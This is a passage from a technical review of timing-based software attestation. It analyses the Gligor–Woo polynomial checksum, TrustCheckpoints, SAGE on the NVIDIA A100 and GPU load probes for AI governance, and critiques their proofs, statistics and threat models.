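The masks are *k*-wise independent, meaning that any *k* of them are as unpredictable as *k* throws of a fair *p*-sided die, so each combination of values has probability 1/*p*^*k*. Larger groups need not be independent, because *k* masks are enough to work out the rest.

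A separate random number for every word would be stronger, but the challenge would be as big as the memory. It would arrive in many packets, and the attacker could start work on the early ones. Gligor and Woo cite a result that this head start can cut the number of multiplications roughly in half. Using only *k* random numbers keeps the challenge short, and Gligor and Woo choose *k* so that the numbers also fill the processor's free registers and leave none for the attacker.

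Take a memory of four words, with *p* = 31, *k* = 2, *r*₀ = 5, *r*₁ = 3 and *x* = 10:

| *i* | Word *v*_*i* | Mask *s*_*i* = 5 + 3(*i*+1) | *v*_*i* ⊕ *s*_*i* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 | 22 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 13 | 17 | 28 |

The polynomial is 28*x*³ + 24*x*² + 15*x* + 1. Horner's rule evaluates it without computing any powers of *x*. It starts with the highest coefficient, then repeatedly multiplies by *x* and adds the next one:

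1. 28 × 10 + 24 = 304, which leaves a remainder of 25.
2. 25 × 10 + 15 = 265, which leaves a remainder of 17.
3. 17 × 10 + 1 = 171, which leaves a remainder of 16.

The correct answer is 16. If an attacker changes the third word from 22 to 23, the same steps give 23. With a prime of 31, a blind guess is right once in 31 tries. For 32-bit words, Gligor and Woo use the prime 2³¹ − 1, which lowers the chance to about one in two billion.

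### The bounds, and the machine they hold on

Mathematicians have known for decades that Horner's rule is optimal for evaluating polynomials on ordinary numbers if a program may only add and multiply. That result no longer holds when the arithmetic uses remainders, or when the processor has a full set of instructions. Gligor and Woo prove that the rule is optimal on an idealised computer called the concrete Word Random Access Machine, or cWRAM. It has fixed-length words, a few registers, and all the integer, logic, shift and branch instructions of real processors, with at most two inputs each. Every instruction takes one unit of time, so the running time is the number of instructions executed.

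On this machine, they state that the checksum needs at least

- *k* + 22 words of space, made up of 14 instructions and *k* + 8 words of data, and
- (6*k* − 4) · 6*d* units of time.

An attacker who tries to beat either figure without exceeding the other succeeds with probability at most 3/*p*, or about one in 700 million for 32-bit words. The probability can't be zero because some challenges are easy. If *x* is 0, for example, the answer is just the first masked word, which the attacker can return without running the loop.

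The time formula looks wrong. With *k* = 5, the program as described spends 24 instructions on computing each mask, 2 on applying it to the word, and 6 on the Horner step and its loop, for a total of 32 per word. The formula gives 156, apparently because it multiplies the 26 mask instructions by the 6 in the outer loop instead of adding them. An error here would matter because the paper set out to give an exact bound, but it would be unlikely to affect a verifier, which in practice takes its time limit from measurements.

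The worked example suggests a more awkward problem, which is that a program may be able to compute the masks without multiplying. The masks are 8, 11, 14 and 17, so a program can get each one by adding 3 to the previous one. For larger *k*, it can use a small table of differences to get each mask with *k* − 1 additions. Horner's rule is a good way to evaluate a polynomial at one isolated point, but here the device evaluates the mask polynomial at consecutive points. The shortcut needs some set-up code, so it may not fit within the space bound, and the conference paper leaves its proofs to a technical report. Still, anyone who relies on the theorem should check how it excludes this shortcut.

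**Parallel processors.** The paper's introduction says the model supports multiprocessors, but the model's definition counts the instructions of a single program. The verifier's protocol handles the extra processors. The verifier challenges every processor and device controller at once, and scales the polynomials so that they all finish together and none has time to help another. Processors that share a memory start on different segments of it. Gligor and Woo exclude GPUs in a footnote, arguing that malware on a GPU doesn't survive a power-off.

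The theorem therefore doesn't rule out sharing one polynomial among several cores, and polynomials are easy to share. The example can be regrouped as

(28 · 10 + 24) · 10² + (15 · 10 + 1).

Two cores can compute the brackets in parallel and still get 16. Pioneer alternates additions and XORs to prevent this, because regrouping them would change the result. In the polynomial, each XOR stays inside its own term and the terms are added, so they can be regrouped freely. The check is therefore safe only if the verifier can be sure that every other core is off or fully occupied, which would be hard to ensure on an accelerator.

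Gligor's *What's Necessary to Establish Malware Freedom Unconditionally?* considers how an attacker could exploit differences in the time instructions take. On an early 32-bit Intel design, a Horner step that uses the processor's remainder instruction takes 12.4 cycles per byte, but a longer version that uses only multiplications takes 3.69. If the verifier asks for the short, slow version, an attacker can install the fast one, leave a few bytes of the expected memory contents on disk, and fetch them in the time saved.

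Gligor concludes that the verifier must choose a program with a unique best combination of time and space on the given processor. That brings back much of the old problem, because someone has to establish which program is fastest on each new chip. He also wants all but one core switched off, and caches and interrupts disabled. On a typical ARM processor with sixteen registers, he finds room for at most five random numbers.

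Gligor and Woo ran the polynomial on hardware mainly to show that it was practical, and didn't test it against an attack. On a 1 GHz ARM board with 512 MB of memory, and with *k* = 64, they scaled up a shorter run to estimate that the whole memory would take about 700 seconds. Pioneer's checksum had taken 745 to 768 seconds on the same kind of board. Turning off both caches made the polynomial 53 times slower, which gives an idea of what an attacker might gain by loading the caches before the clock starts.

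### Restore a clean state, then prove it

Doku and Dinda did test it against attacks. Their system also has a different purpose from Pioneer's. It returns the device to a saved clean state, called a checkpoint, and then checks that the restore worked. An owner who suspects an intrusion could use it to find out whether the device is clean again, even if the intruder has stolen every key on the device.

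The device is a RockPro64 board, of which they use one ARM Cortex-A53 core. The procedure has these steps:

1. On a trusted board, the owner sets up the approved software, times the checksum repeatedly and records a checkpoint. This holds the processor's registers, the 192 KB of fast memory on the chip (SRAM) and selected parts of the 4 GB of slower main memory (DRAM).
2. A second RockPro64 draws the random numbers and passes them to a Raspberry Pi Pico, a small microcontroller board connected to the device by a serial link.
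3. The Pico forwards the challenge, tells the device to restore the checkpoint and starts its clock.
4. The device computes the polynomial over its memory and returns the result.
5. The Pico records the time, and the second board judges both the time and the result.

Checking all of main memory is slow, so the system normally checks only the SRAM, which holds a hash of the full checkpoint and the code to verify it. Once the SRAM passes, this code hashes the copy of the checkpoint in main memory and fills the rest of that memory with zeros.

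The checksum makes 500 passes over the SRAM. Each pass reads every word once, in a shuffled order that depends on a random seed in the challenge. A small cipher computes the addresses one at a time, so the device doesn't have to store the order. The masks change on every pass, and the running total carries over from one pass to the next.

### Why hidden code has to move on every pass

Suppose one word of malicious code replaces an approved word in the SRAM. To get the right answer, the attacker needs the approved word once per pass. The attacker can't reuse that word's contribution from the previous pass, because the mask has changed. There is also nowhere fast to keep a copy of the word, since the checked contents fill the SRAM and the random numbers and loop variables fill the registers.

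The spare copy must therefore live in slower memory that the check doesn't cover. On each pass the attacker has to bring the approved word in and, if it wants to keep its own code, put that back afterwards. If one exchange costs Δ*T*, then *P* passes add

*P* · Δ*T*,

and the verifier chooses *P* large enough for this to stand out from the timing noise.

SWATT forced an attacker to test every address, but in TrustCheckpoints the seed arrives with the challenge and fixes the whole order of memory reads. An attacker can therefore calculate when the changed word is due and run the ordinary loop until then. This adds very little delay beyond the access to slow memory, so the system needs hundreds of passes.

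Doku and Dinda ran the check 50 times on a clean device and 50 times with each of two attacks. The first attack exchanged a single word with main memory on each pass. The second used memory-mapped I/O space, addresses that belong to the chip's peripherals and respond faster than main memory.

| Condition | Mean time | Standard deviation | Added delay | Share of run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.590 s | 185 µs | – | – |
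| Word kept in main memory | 9.594 s | 130 µs | about 4,000 µs | 0.04% |
| Word kept in I/O memory | 9.591 s | 128 µs | about 1,000 µs | 0.01% |

The delays are about 22 and 5 standard deviations of the clean times. As a share of the run, they are tiny compared with the delays from the best attacks on Pioneer and Checkmate, which added 1% and 1.7%. The test can detect them only because run times vary very little on a bare processor core with interrupts off. The printed means are rounded to the nearest thousand microseconds, so the delays are approximate, especially the smaller one.

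### How strong the evidence is

Doku and Dinda tried three statistical rules for judging a single response, and none of them missed an attack in 50 runs. They describe the miss rate as near zero, but 50 runs are too few to establish that. A rule that misses 5.8% of attacks would still catch all 50 about one time in 20, so the results are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

The distance between the averages is better evidence than the count of errors. If response times follow a normal distribution, an attack that arrives 22 standard deviations late will practically never pass. But this holds only if rare, extreme response times follow the same distribution as common ones, and 50 runs contain very few extremes.

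The false-alarm figure for the percentile rule can't be right as described. The rule flags any response below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile of the clean runs, so it should flag about 5% of those same runs, or two or three out of 50. TrustCheckpoints reports none. The coded rule may differ from the one described, but either way the figure doesn't measure how often a clean device would fail.

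In the full-memory test, a single pass over all 4 GB takes almost 29 minutes. The attack here was one 512-byte read and write to a memory card near the start of the scan. It added 3.6 seconds, which Doku and Dinda describe as more than 200 standard deviations. They also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how likely two sets of measurements are to differ this much if they come from the same distribution. The p-value was 0.097, above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, and this is hard to reconcile with so large a gap.

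A very small number of runs would explain it. When all the attacked runs are slower than all the clean ones, the usual approximation for this test gives a p-value of 0.097 for two attacked runs and two clean ones. With 50 runs of each kind, the same approximation gives the p-value published for the SRAM test. If there were only two runs of each kind, the standard deviation means very little, and so does a distance of 200 standard deviations.

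The 3.6-second delay is also oddly long, since a 512-byte operation on a memory card normally takes milliseconds. Most of the delay probably came from something else, such as waking the card up. An attacker who had the card ready might add only a few milliseconds, less than the variation of about 17 milliseconds between clean runs. Because there is only one pass, the delay doesn't accumulate. The experiment shows little more than that the verifier can detect a very clumsy attack on main memory.

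In the design, the owner calibrates a reference board and sends its baseline to every device of the same model. Doku and Dinda describe tests on one RockPro64 and don't report how well its baseline fits another. Kovah and colleagues had made this comparison with 31 PCs, but on a much coarser scale. The quartz crystals that set a processor's clock commonly differ by tens of parts per million. A difference of 50 parts per million would change a 9.59-second response time by about 480 µs, roughly half the delay from the I/O attack. Calibrating each device separately would solve this, provided the owner can do it while the device is known to be clean.

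### Whether the program is the fastest

The weakest part of the case is the claim that nobody can compute the answer faster. Doku and Dinda say that their assembly code reaches the theoretical minimum of one read, one multiplication and one addition per word, with no wasted cycles. The measured speed doesn't fit this description. The SRAM holds 24,576 words of 64 bits, so 500 passes make 12.3 million reads. The run takes 9.59 seconds, which is 0.78 µs per read, or 780 cycles on a 1 GHz processor. Most of that time must go into making the masks, shuffling the addresses and reducing large products to remainders.

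An attacker who saved just one of those 780 cycles on each read would save about 12,000 µs over the whole run. That is three times the delay from the main-memory attack and twelve times the delay from the I/O attack, so it would be enough to hide either. Gligor and Woo's theorem doesn't rule out such a saving, because it covers neither the cipher that shuffles the addresses nor a processor whose instructions take different times. The shuffling does block the shortcut of adding a constant to get the next mask, but the order is the same on every pass. An attacker might compute the order once and read it from a table on the other 499 passes, if that is quicker than running the cipher again.

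The paper is also inconsistent about where the addresses come from. It argues that advanced processors and vector instructions can't speed up the check because each address depends on the previous result, as in SWATT. In the printed algorithm, however, each address depends only on the seed and the position in the pass. A program can therefore prepare future addresses and masks while it waits for a multiplication, or give half of the terms to a second core and combine the two halves at the end. The driver shuts down the other cores, but the verifier needs evidence that they stayed off.

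This weakens the claim for large out-of-order processors more than it weakens the result on the Cortex-A53, a simple core that can overlap little work. Even on the A53, someone would need to try seriously to write a faster version before anyone could rely on a margin of 0.01%. The designers could easily fix the weakness by using the running result to choose the next address, although the check might then need more reads to cover every word.

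It is also unclear whether the tested attacks were the fastest available. A delay of 4,000 µs over 500 passes is 8 µs per pass, while an ordinary read from main memory takes around 0.1 µs. An attacker who needed only one such read per pass would add 50 µs in total, well within the noise. A real attacker would have to displace more than one word, because the code that fetches the missing word also takes up space. With twenty displaced words, the delay would be 1,000 µs. The single-instruction attack that Doku and Dinda present as the hardest case may therefore be unrealistically small, but their version also seems unusually slow.

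### What the design needs

TrustCheckpoints runs on an unmodified board, but it needs the same fixed clock, silent peripherals and steady link as other timed checks. Doku and Dinda would like an external circuit to lock the clock frequency. Peripherals can add timing noise, and a network card or storage controller can also write to memory directly, so it could restore malicious code after the check. The prototype's serial link varies by several microseconds, and a better one would allow far fewer passes. The device must also be cut off from any helper device for the whole 9.6 seconds.

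The experiments didn't meet all of these conditions because background peripherals stayed active. This counts partly in the system's favour, since the noise might have been lower without them. Some processors have interrupts that software can't disable, and the system repeats the check if one occurs.

The last requirement is access to the firmware. The checksum runs inside ARM Trusted Firmware, at the processor's highest privilege level. Doku and Dinda added 1,464 lines of C and 127 lines of assembly to this firmware. They made smaller changes to Linux and comparable ones to a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system. They could do this because the firmware is open and the board accepts a modified version. They expect much more trouble on modern PCs, where the manufacturer's firmware installs its own interrupt routines at startup and then prevents inspection of them. They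 also warn that any closed component between the verifier and the checksum could defeat the check without anyone noticing, and they recommend hardware with fully open specifications. Data-centre GPUs fall far short of this recommendation because their firmware is closed and vendor-signed.

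## SAGE: a timed checksum on an NVIDIA A100

A data-centre GPU's firmware is closed to outsiders, so SAGE runs above it, as a GPU kernel. Ivanov and colleagues built it for the A100 following Pioneer's design, in which a small piece of code checks itself and then starts the user's program.

The verifier runs on the same server as the GPU, in an SGX enclave, the trusted execution environment of some Intel processors. A message over the bus between processor and GPU takes about half a microsecond, so SAGE avoids most of the network noise that affected Checkmate.

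### Leaving the GPU no spare time

SAGE has to keep all 108 multiprocessors of the A100 busy so that an attacker has no idle cycles to use, whereas Pioneer had to fill only one processor core. Ivanov and colleagues run 2,048 threads on each multiprocessor, the most it can hold, for a total of 221,184. Each thread gets 32 registers, so the threads on a multiprocessor use all 65,536 of its registers. Altered code that needs one more register has to keep the value in shared memory, which is much slower.

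The code also has to use every clock cycle. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps. Each multiprocessor has four schedulers, and in each cycle a scheduler can start one instruction for one of its 16 warps. Two pipelines do most of the integer work. One multiplies and adds, and the other handles shifts and logic. Each pipeline accepts a new instruction only every second cycle, so the code alternates between them.

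Waits for main memory are the hardest to hide. Suppose a warp has *X* cycles of useful work for each read and then waits for *Y* cycles. Meanwhile the other 15 warps on the same scheduler can do 15*X* cycles of work, so the wait costs nothing as long as

*Y* ≤ 15*X*.

Filling a 250-cycle wait therefore takes at least 17 useful instructions. With only 10, the scheduler would be idle for 100 of every 260 cycles, and an attacker could use those idle cycles without slowing the checksum. SAGE fills the wait with arithmetic that feeds into the result. The main version reached 99% of the GPU's peak rate.

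### Programming without a manual

Programmers normally write for NVIDIA GPUs in a form of C++. A compiler turns this into PTX, a documented assembly language for an imaginary machine, and NVIDIA's assembler turns PTX into SASS, the instructions that the chip executes. NVIDIA publishes very little about SASS. The assembler also chooses the registers and the order of the instructions, but SAGE's designers needed to control both.

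Ivanov and colleagues worked out the SASS instruction format by running code samples and NVIDIA's libraries through the company's disassembler and comparing the output with the raw bits. Each instruction is 128 bits long, and some of those bits set how long the hardware waits before the next instruction and which memory reads must finish first. The researchers then wrote a program that generates SASS directly and patches it into the compiled file.

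SAGE's version ran about 230% faster than the same checksum written in PTX, even with the assembler's strongest optimisation. If SAGE had timed the assembler's output, anyone with better tools could have replaced it with much faster code and left most of the run time unused. SAGE reports that full control over instruction order was very difficult to achieve without NVIDIA's help, so someone with inside knowledge might be able to write even faster code.

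### One pass through the loop

Each multiprocessor receives its own challenge and uses it to set the starting values of its threads. Each thread then repeats these steps:

1. It raises its pass counter and checks whether it has finished.
2. It uses its running checksum *C* to pick an address in the region that holds the checksum code, and requests the 32-bit word stored there.
3. While the read is under way, it updates other registers with shifts and additions.
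4. When the word arrives, it adds the word to *C*.
5. In some versions, it rewrites one of its own instructions using *C*, then executes that instruction.

As in SWATT, each memory address depends on the checksum so far. At the end, the GPU adds up all the threads' results and returns a 32-bit number, which a blind guess would match about once in 4 billion tries.

The filler arithmetic in step 3 has two forms, *X* ← *X* + (*X* << *N*) and *X* ← *X* + (*X* >> *N*), where << and >> shift the bits of *X* left and right by *N* places. The check is sound only if no shorter sequence gives the same result. Ivanov and colleagues expected long or badly chosen sequences to have shortcuts, so they used the memory reads to break the arithmetic into short stretches.

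However, a shortcut works on just two steps. Shifting left by *N* places multiplies a number by 2^*N*, so the first form multiplies *X* by 1 + 2^*N*. Two such steps with shifts of 3 and 5 multiply it by 9 and then by 33, which is the same as multiplying once by 297. In the sample loop on Ivanov and colleagues' slides, one register gets only left shifts and the next gets only right shifts, which makes this shortcut possible. If the real code has the same pattern, an attacker could merge many of the left shifts. The run wouldn't get shorter, because the other pipeline would still have to execute all its right shifts, but the attacker could put their own instructions in the freed slots. The designers could prevent this by alternating left and right shifts on each register, since a right shift discards bits and doesn't reduce to a multiplication.

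### Tying the answer to the running code

Like Pioneer, SAGE has to stop an attacker from running an altered copy of the code while the checksum reads the original. In their 2022 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues rule out adding the program counter directly to the checksum because an attacker could substitute a constant for it. Pioneer's designers ruled this out for the same reason.

SAGE uses self-modifying code. One instruction in the loop is *C* ← *C* + (*C* >> *N*), where the number *N* is part of the instruction. On every pass, the thread overwrites *N* with a value that depends on the current checksum. An attacker who runs a copy of the code has to overwrite *N* both in the approved code, which the checksum reads, and in the copy that is running. The second write adds time to every pass.

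The GPU doesn't run the changed instruction straight away. It keeps recently used instructions in a cache, and overwriting an instruction in memory doesn't update the cached copy. The A100 has no command for clearing this cache, so the only way to refresh it is to overflow it with a loop of more than 128 KB. SAGE's loop therefore had to grow from 428 instructions to 8,342.

### What the timings show

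Ivanov and colleagues timed four versions of the checksum and measured how long two ordinary processors needed to work out the correct answer.

| Version | Instructions per pass | Passes | Mean time on GPU | Share of peak rate | Verifier's time (AMD / Intel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 428 | 100,000 | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Main, one instruction added | 429 | 100,000 | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
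| Self-modifying | 8,342 | 1,000 | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s / 47 s |
| Self-modifying, with inner loop | 8,342 + 5,000 × 216 | 1,000 | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

Across 100 runs, the main version's times had a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. The time limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.4964 seconds. The altered version's shortest time was 0.4966 seconds, just above the limit, and the designers concluded that nobody can insert an instruction without detection.

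The gap between the limit and that shortest time is 0.2 milliseconds, or 0.04% of the run. The designers don't give the spread of the altered runs, so the miss rate can't be calculated. If the altered times had varied as much as the clean ones, about 7% of them would have finished within the limit, and the fastest of 100 would have taken around 0.4954 seconds. The altered runs probably varied less than that, but it is hard to be sure because the designers describe the minimum as "averaged over 100 runs" without making clear what it is the minimum of. Even if none of 100 altered runs passed, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

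The added instruction also slowed the run about three times as much as expected. One more instruction in a loop of 428 should lengthen the run by 1/428, or 1.15 milliseconds, but the measured delay was 3.6 milliseconds, perhaps because the instruction upset the alternation between the two pipelines. An attacker who found a better place for it might reduce the mean to about 0.4953 seconds, which is below the limit. If the spread were the same as the clean version's, roughly nine runs in ten would pass.

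However, few attacks need only one extra instruction. Data substitution, for example, has to test the address before every read, which takes at least two instructions. Ivanov and colleagues mention 2.5 million reads in a different calculation. If each thread makes that many reads in the timed run, each pass contains 25 reads, and the attack adds at least 50 instructions to it. The run would then take about 12% longer, and the verifier would almost certainly detect it.

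A memory copy attack on the main version needs no extra instructions. The attacker runs an exact copy of the loop at another address, followed by a different ending, and points it at the approved code, so every pass takes the same time as before. SAGE's defence against this is self-modifying code, which the main version doesn't have. The published margin is therefore for a version that an attacker can defeat without being late.

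The versions that do have the defence are much weaker on timing. With the longer loop, the GPU spends so much time fetching instructions that it runs at only 75% of its peak rate, and an attacker might use the spare capacity. Adding one instruction to the loop of 8,342 increases the running time by only 0.012%, or 16 microseconds.

Adding an inner loop filled the idle time but made the answer slow to verify. The Intel processor needed 2,337 seconds (39 minutes), which the designers consider impractical. The inner loop also reduces how much an attack would slow the checksum. A rewritten instruction can take effect only when the cache refreshes, about once per outer pass, so the attacker has to patch their copy only about 1,000 times in 12.4 seconds. Each instruction in the patch would add around 11 microseconds in total. Ivanov and colleagues report no attack on either self-modifying version.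 They think NVIDIA could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the cache, since GPUs already have a similar one for data.

Even for the main version, the verifier has to repeat the work of 221,184 GPU threads on an ordinary processor. The Intel chip took 102 seconds to verify half a second of GPU time, so hourly checks of eight GPUs would keep it busy for nearly 14 minutes each hour. The verifier can do this work in advance, though, because it chooses the challenge. Shankar and colleagues' old objection to the verifier's workload is stronger here, because a GPU is so much faster than the processor that checks it.

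### How much memory the checksum reads

Ivanov and colleagues calculate the chance that the checksum never reads a given word. For 2.5 million reads spread over 524,288 words, they get

(1 − 1/524,288)^2,500,000 = 0.0085,

and call this negligible. It is the chance for one particular word, though. Over the whole region it would leave about 4,450 words unread on average, enough room for a small program. The 2022 preprint by Ivanov and colleagues used 100,000 reads and printed 0.082, but the correct value is 0.83, which means that most of the region would go unread.

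However, the calculation covers only one thread. If each of the 221,184 threads makes just one read per pass, the timed run makes 22 billion reads, or about 42,000 per word. Coverage is therefore practically complete, as long as the threads' addresses are as random as the designers assume.

The SAGE paper also gives the size of the region as 524,288 bytes in one place and 524,288 four-byte words in another. If the region is the smaller size, 524,288 bytes, even a single thread making 2.5 million reads would leave a word unread in fewer than one run in a thousand.

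The checked region holds the checksum code and random filler, and takes up between 1/80,000 and 1/20,000 of the memory on a 40 GB card. A pass does not directly verify the rest of the memory, including any model weights there. Verifying anything else depends on what the checked code does next.

### From a passed check to a running program

The verifier now has to send a program to the GPU over a bus that an attacker may be able to read and alter. To protect the program, the two need a shared key, which the GPU did not have at the start. SAGE adapts SAKE, a protocol that some of Pioneer's designers wrote for sensors. The protocol combines the checksum with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret by swapping public numbers. Below, *H* is a hash function, and *g* and *p* are public numbers.

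1. The verifier picks a secret number *a* and computes *v*₀ = *g*^*a* mod *p*. It hashes this twice to get *v*₁ and *v*₂, sends *v*₂ as the challenge and starts its clock.
2. The GPU computes the checksum *c*, draws a random number *r*, and computes *w*₀ = *H*(*c*, *r*). It hashes *w*₀ twice to get *w*₁ and *w*₂, and sends *w*₂ with an authentication tag that only someone who knows *c* can make.
3. The verifier stops the clock and checks the time and the tag.
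4. The GPU picks its own secret *b* and computes *k* = *g*^*b* mod *p*. The verifier reveals *v*₁, and the GPU replies with *w*₁, *k* and a tag on *k* that uses *w*₀ as its key.
5. The verifier reveals *v*₀ and the GPU reveals *r*, so that each can check the earlier messages.
6. Both sides compute *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*, which becomes their shared key.

The checksum stays secret only briefly, because anyone with the code and the challenge can eventually compute it. But only a machine that has already computed it can send a valid tag before the time limit. The hashes link all the later messages to *w*₂, so an attacker who computes *c* afterwards is too late to replace them. The protocol is easy to get wrong. The preprint version by Ivanov and colleagues used *w*₂, which anyone on the bus would already have seen, as the key for the tag on *k*.

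The designers checked the published protocol with Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols. The proof assumes that the checksum provides a short-lived secret, so its conclusions depend on the timing test being reliable.

Generating random numbers is another difficulty. The GPU gets them from the unpredictable results of many threads writing to the same memory at once, which takes about 8 milliseconds for 256 bits. If it generates *r* while the clock is running, an attacker could prepare *r* beforehand and save 8 milliseconds, more than twice the delay from the added instruction. Generating it before the clock starts means relying on software that has not yet been checked.

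**Starting the user's program.** In the preprint, the checked code calls the user's program as an ordinary function, so the GPU's scheduler can't run anything else between the two. This closes the time-of-check gap at launch, much as Pioneer did. The key protects code and data on their way to the GPU, where the checked code decrypts them.

However, Ivanov and colleagues require users to write GPU kernels that occupy the whole GPU, because an attacker could otherwise use the spare capacity. They also say that the verifier must repeat the check before the user runs another kernel, although they designed the checked code to accept a series of commands. An AI model launches a long series of kernels for each word it produces, so repeating a half-second check before each one would be impractical.

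**Slowdown of user programs.** A kernel runs at normal speed once it has started. In the preprint's test, a large matrix multiplication took 215 million cycles with or without SAGE. The extra time comes from starting kernels and moving data. Kernels that took more than 14.24 milliseconds without SAGE took less than 5% longer with it. According to the slides of Ivanov and colleagues, copying data took up to 30% longer, and a neural network with two layers and fewer than 80,000 weights ran less than 13% slower. None of these figures includes encryption.

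The relative overhead may be larger for shorter kernels. For a kernel that takes 14.24 milliseconds, a 5% overhead is about 0.7 milliseconds. If most of that is a fixed delay at each launch, a one-millisecond kernel would take about 70% longer, and many of the kernels in a language model are shorter still. Ivanov and colleagues left support for libraries such as TensorFlow to future work. These libraries divide their work between the processor and the GPU, and an ordinary inference server depends on them.

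### What the verifier has to trust

SAGE needs no secret key in the GPU, but the whole system still depends on trusted hardware. An outside party can rely on the verifier only after confirming that it runs in an SGX enclave, and that confirmation depends on keys Intel builds into its processors. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX with practical attacks.

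Measuring time reliably inside the enclave is also difficult, because the enclave has no independent clock and normally reads the processor's cycle counter, which a hypervisor can shift or slow down. SAGE's threat model gives the attacker control of the hypervisor, so the designers would need to show that the attacker can't hide a few milliseconds of delay this way.

The verifier must also trust the GPU's hardware and firmware and, as in other timed checks, know its exact configuration. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't use undocumented features of the GPU, and say that ruling out such attacks is the manufacturer's job. This assumption is strange because SAGE's own checksum depends on undocumented instructions.

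It is less clear whether the driver must be trusted. The preprint and the slides list the GPU driver and runtime, the software through which programs control the card, as trusted. The 2023 paper assumes the attacker has full control of the operating system and doesn't list the driver as trusted. But its protection of the user's data relies on a guarantee in NVIDIA's software that the driver's normal interface can't reach memory that a GPU program has allocated for itself. An attacker who can rewrite the driver doesn't have to use that interface. It therefore seems safer to count the driver as trusted, in which case a pass doesn't show whether the firmware or the driver, the two lowest layers of an inference stack, has been altered.

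The attacker in the published version (2023) is also weaker than in the preprint (2022). The preprint's attacker could have physical access to the server, though not to the inside of the GPU chip. The published version considers only a remote intruder, as the earlier timed checks did.

### Helper devices

Helper devices are a more serious problem on GPUs than they were on office PCs, because data centres have many identical machines linked by very fast connections. Ivanov and colleagues treat a helper on another machine separately from a helper in the same server.

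To guard against a helper on another machine, SAGE relies on the network delay and proposes using fewer passes, so that the time limit is shorter than that delay. SAGE doesn't test this, and its own figures suggest that it wouldn't work inside a data centre. The limit allows 2.25 milliseconds more than the average run. A round trip to another rack often takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so an identical A100 there could answer on the prover's behalf and almost always pass. A GPU 10% faster would finish 45 milliseconds early, enough time for a signal to travel 4,500 kilometres through optical fibre and back.

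Shortening the run doesn't solve this. Each pass takes about 5 microseconds, so a run of a tenth of a millisecond allows only 20 passes. In SAGE's experiment, the added instruction lengthened each pass by 36 nanoseconds, or 0.7 microseconds over 20 passes. A message over the bus takes almost as long, and starting a GPU kernel normally takes several microseconds. On these figures, no run is both long enough for the verifier to detect altered code and short enough to exclude a helper.

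SAGE suggests checking the GPUs in a server one after another, starting with the most powerful and keeping control of each one that has passed. This stops a fast GPU from helping a slower one later. It gives little protection in a typical AI server with eight identical GPUs, because any of the other seven can compute the first one's checksum for it.

The unchecked GPUs could also help compute the checksum. SAGE's threads don't exchange data until the GPU adds up their results at the end, so two GPUs could each run half of the threads and finish in about half the time. It would be better to challenge all eight GPUs at once, since each would then be busy with its own checksum. Gligor and Woo's protocol does something similar with the processors in one machine. The verifier would still have to be sure that no GPU outside the server could help.

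### Newer GPUs

SAGE doesn't seem to have a direct successor on newer chips. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the closest earlier work on GPUs. The notes published with Ivanov and colleagues' code specify an A100 and version 11 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, and warn that version 12 can make the program hang or run for an unexpected time. The code last changed in June 2023. In their paper, Ivanov and colleagues expected small changes to adapt their code generator to the Volta and Turing generations, but both are older than the A100.

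One reason for the lack of interest is probably that NVIDIA now offers attestation with a built-in key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the verifier checks with NVIDIA that the GPU's certificates are still valid, then obtains NVIDIA's reference files for the driver and firmware versions listed in the GPU's signed report. This covers the two layers that SAGE trusts without checking, but it depends on NVIDIA at every step.

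Ivanov and colleagues argued that the two methods complement each other, and that the guarantees hold as long as either method is secure. That is true only of guarantees that both methods give. If someone extracts NVIDIA's key from a GPU, for example, SAGE can't check the firmware instead.

Lindenmeier and colleagues note that approved code can still misbehave after the check if an attacker exploits a bug in it, for example by sending input that overflows a buffer and changes which instruction runs next. Researchers demonstrated such an attack on GPUs in 2024. NVIDIA GPUs also can't mark memory as data only, so an attacker who can write to memory may be able to run what they wrote. SAGE would detect neither problem because its checksum would already have finished. WarpGuard records the path a GPU program takes and compares it with the allowed paths. It caught a version of the 2024 attack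 on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots, but it depends on a trusted operating system and driver and doesn't use timing.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, do use timing on newer GPUs, but for a different purpose. They measure how long each multiprocessor takes to read different parts of memory. A B200 consists of two joined chips, and a read that crosses between them takes about 30 cycles longer. An H200 and an older V100 each show a different pattern. Such measurements could help confirm the GPU model, which SAGE's verifier must know beforehand. They don't reveal what firmware or software is running, and Alpay and Alpay don't claim otherwise.

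They also argue that the pattern is specific enough to expose a helper, because another GPU wouldn't reproduce the original's recorded timings. This would be very useful to a system like SAGE. But the timings reach the verifier as ordinary data through a host the operator controls, so an operator who has recorded the right pattern could replay it while a different GPU does the work.

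## Memory and load probes on GPUs for AI governance

SAGE assumes that the GPU's firmware can be trusted. Monfared and colleagues drop that assumption but ask an easier question: can a verifier tell from response times how busy a GPU is and whether its memory is free? A regulator might want to know, for example, whether accelerators their owner has declared idle are training a model.

The signals are heuristic. A late answer suggests that something else is using the GPU, but not which program. An approved chatbot and a forbidden one with the same workload would cause the same delay. SAGE makes a stronger claim because its claim is about the code itself.

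The experiments used an H100 and a T4, a small data-centre GPU from 2018, and nobody tried to beat the probes. Some of the published times come from the GPU's own clock, which a verifier that distrusts the GPU can't rely on. This makes little difference for puzzles that last many seconds, because the verifier's clock would give almost the same result.

### Hashing, squaring and multiplying matrices

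Three of the four probes are puzzles that keep part of the chip busy.

**Hash puzzles.** The verifier sends a random value. The prover hashes it with one input after another until the result falls below a target number, and the verifier checks the winning input with a single hash. Bitcoin miners do the same kind of work. Monfared and colleagues use Argon2id, a password-hashing function with adjustable memory use, and set it to 1 MiB per attempt so the puzzle loads the GPU's memory as well as its arithmetic units.

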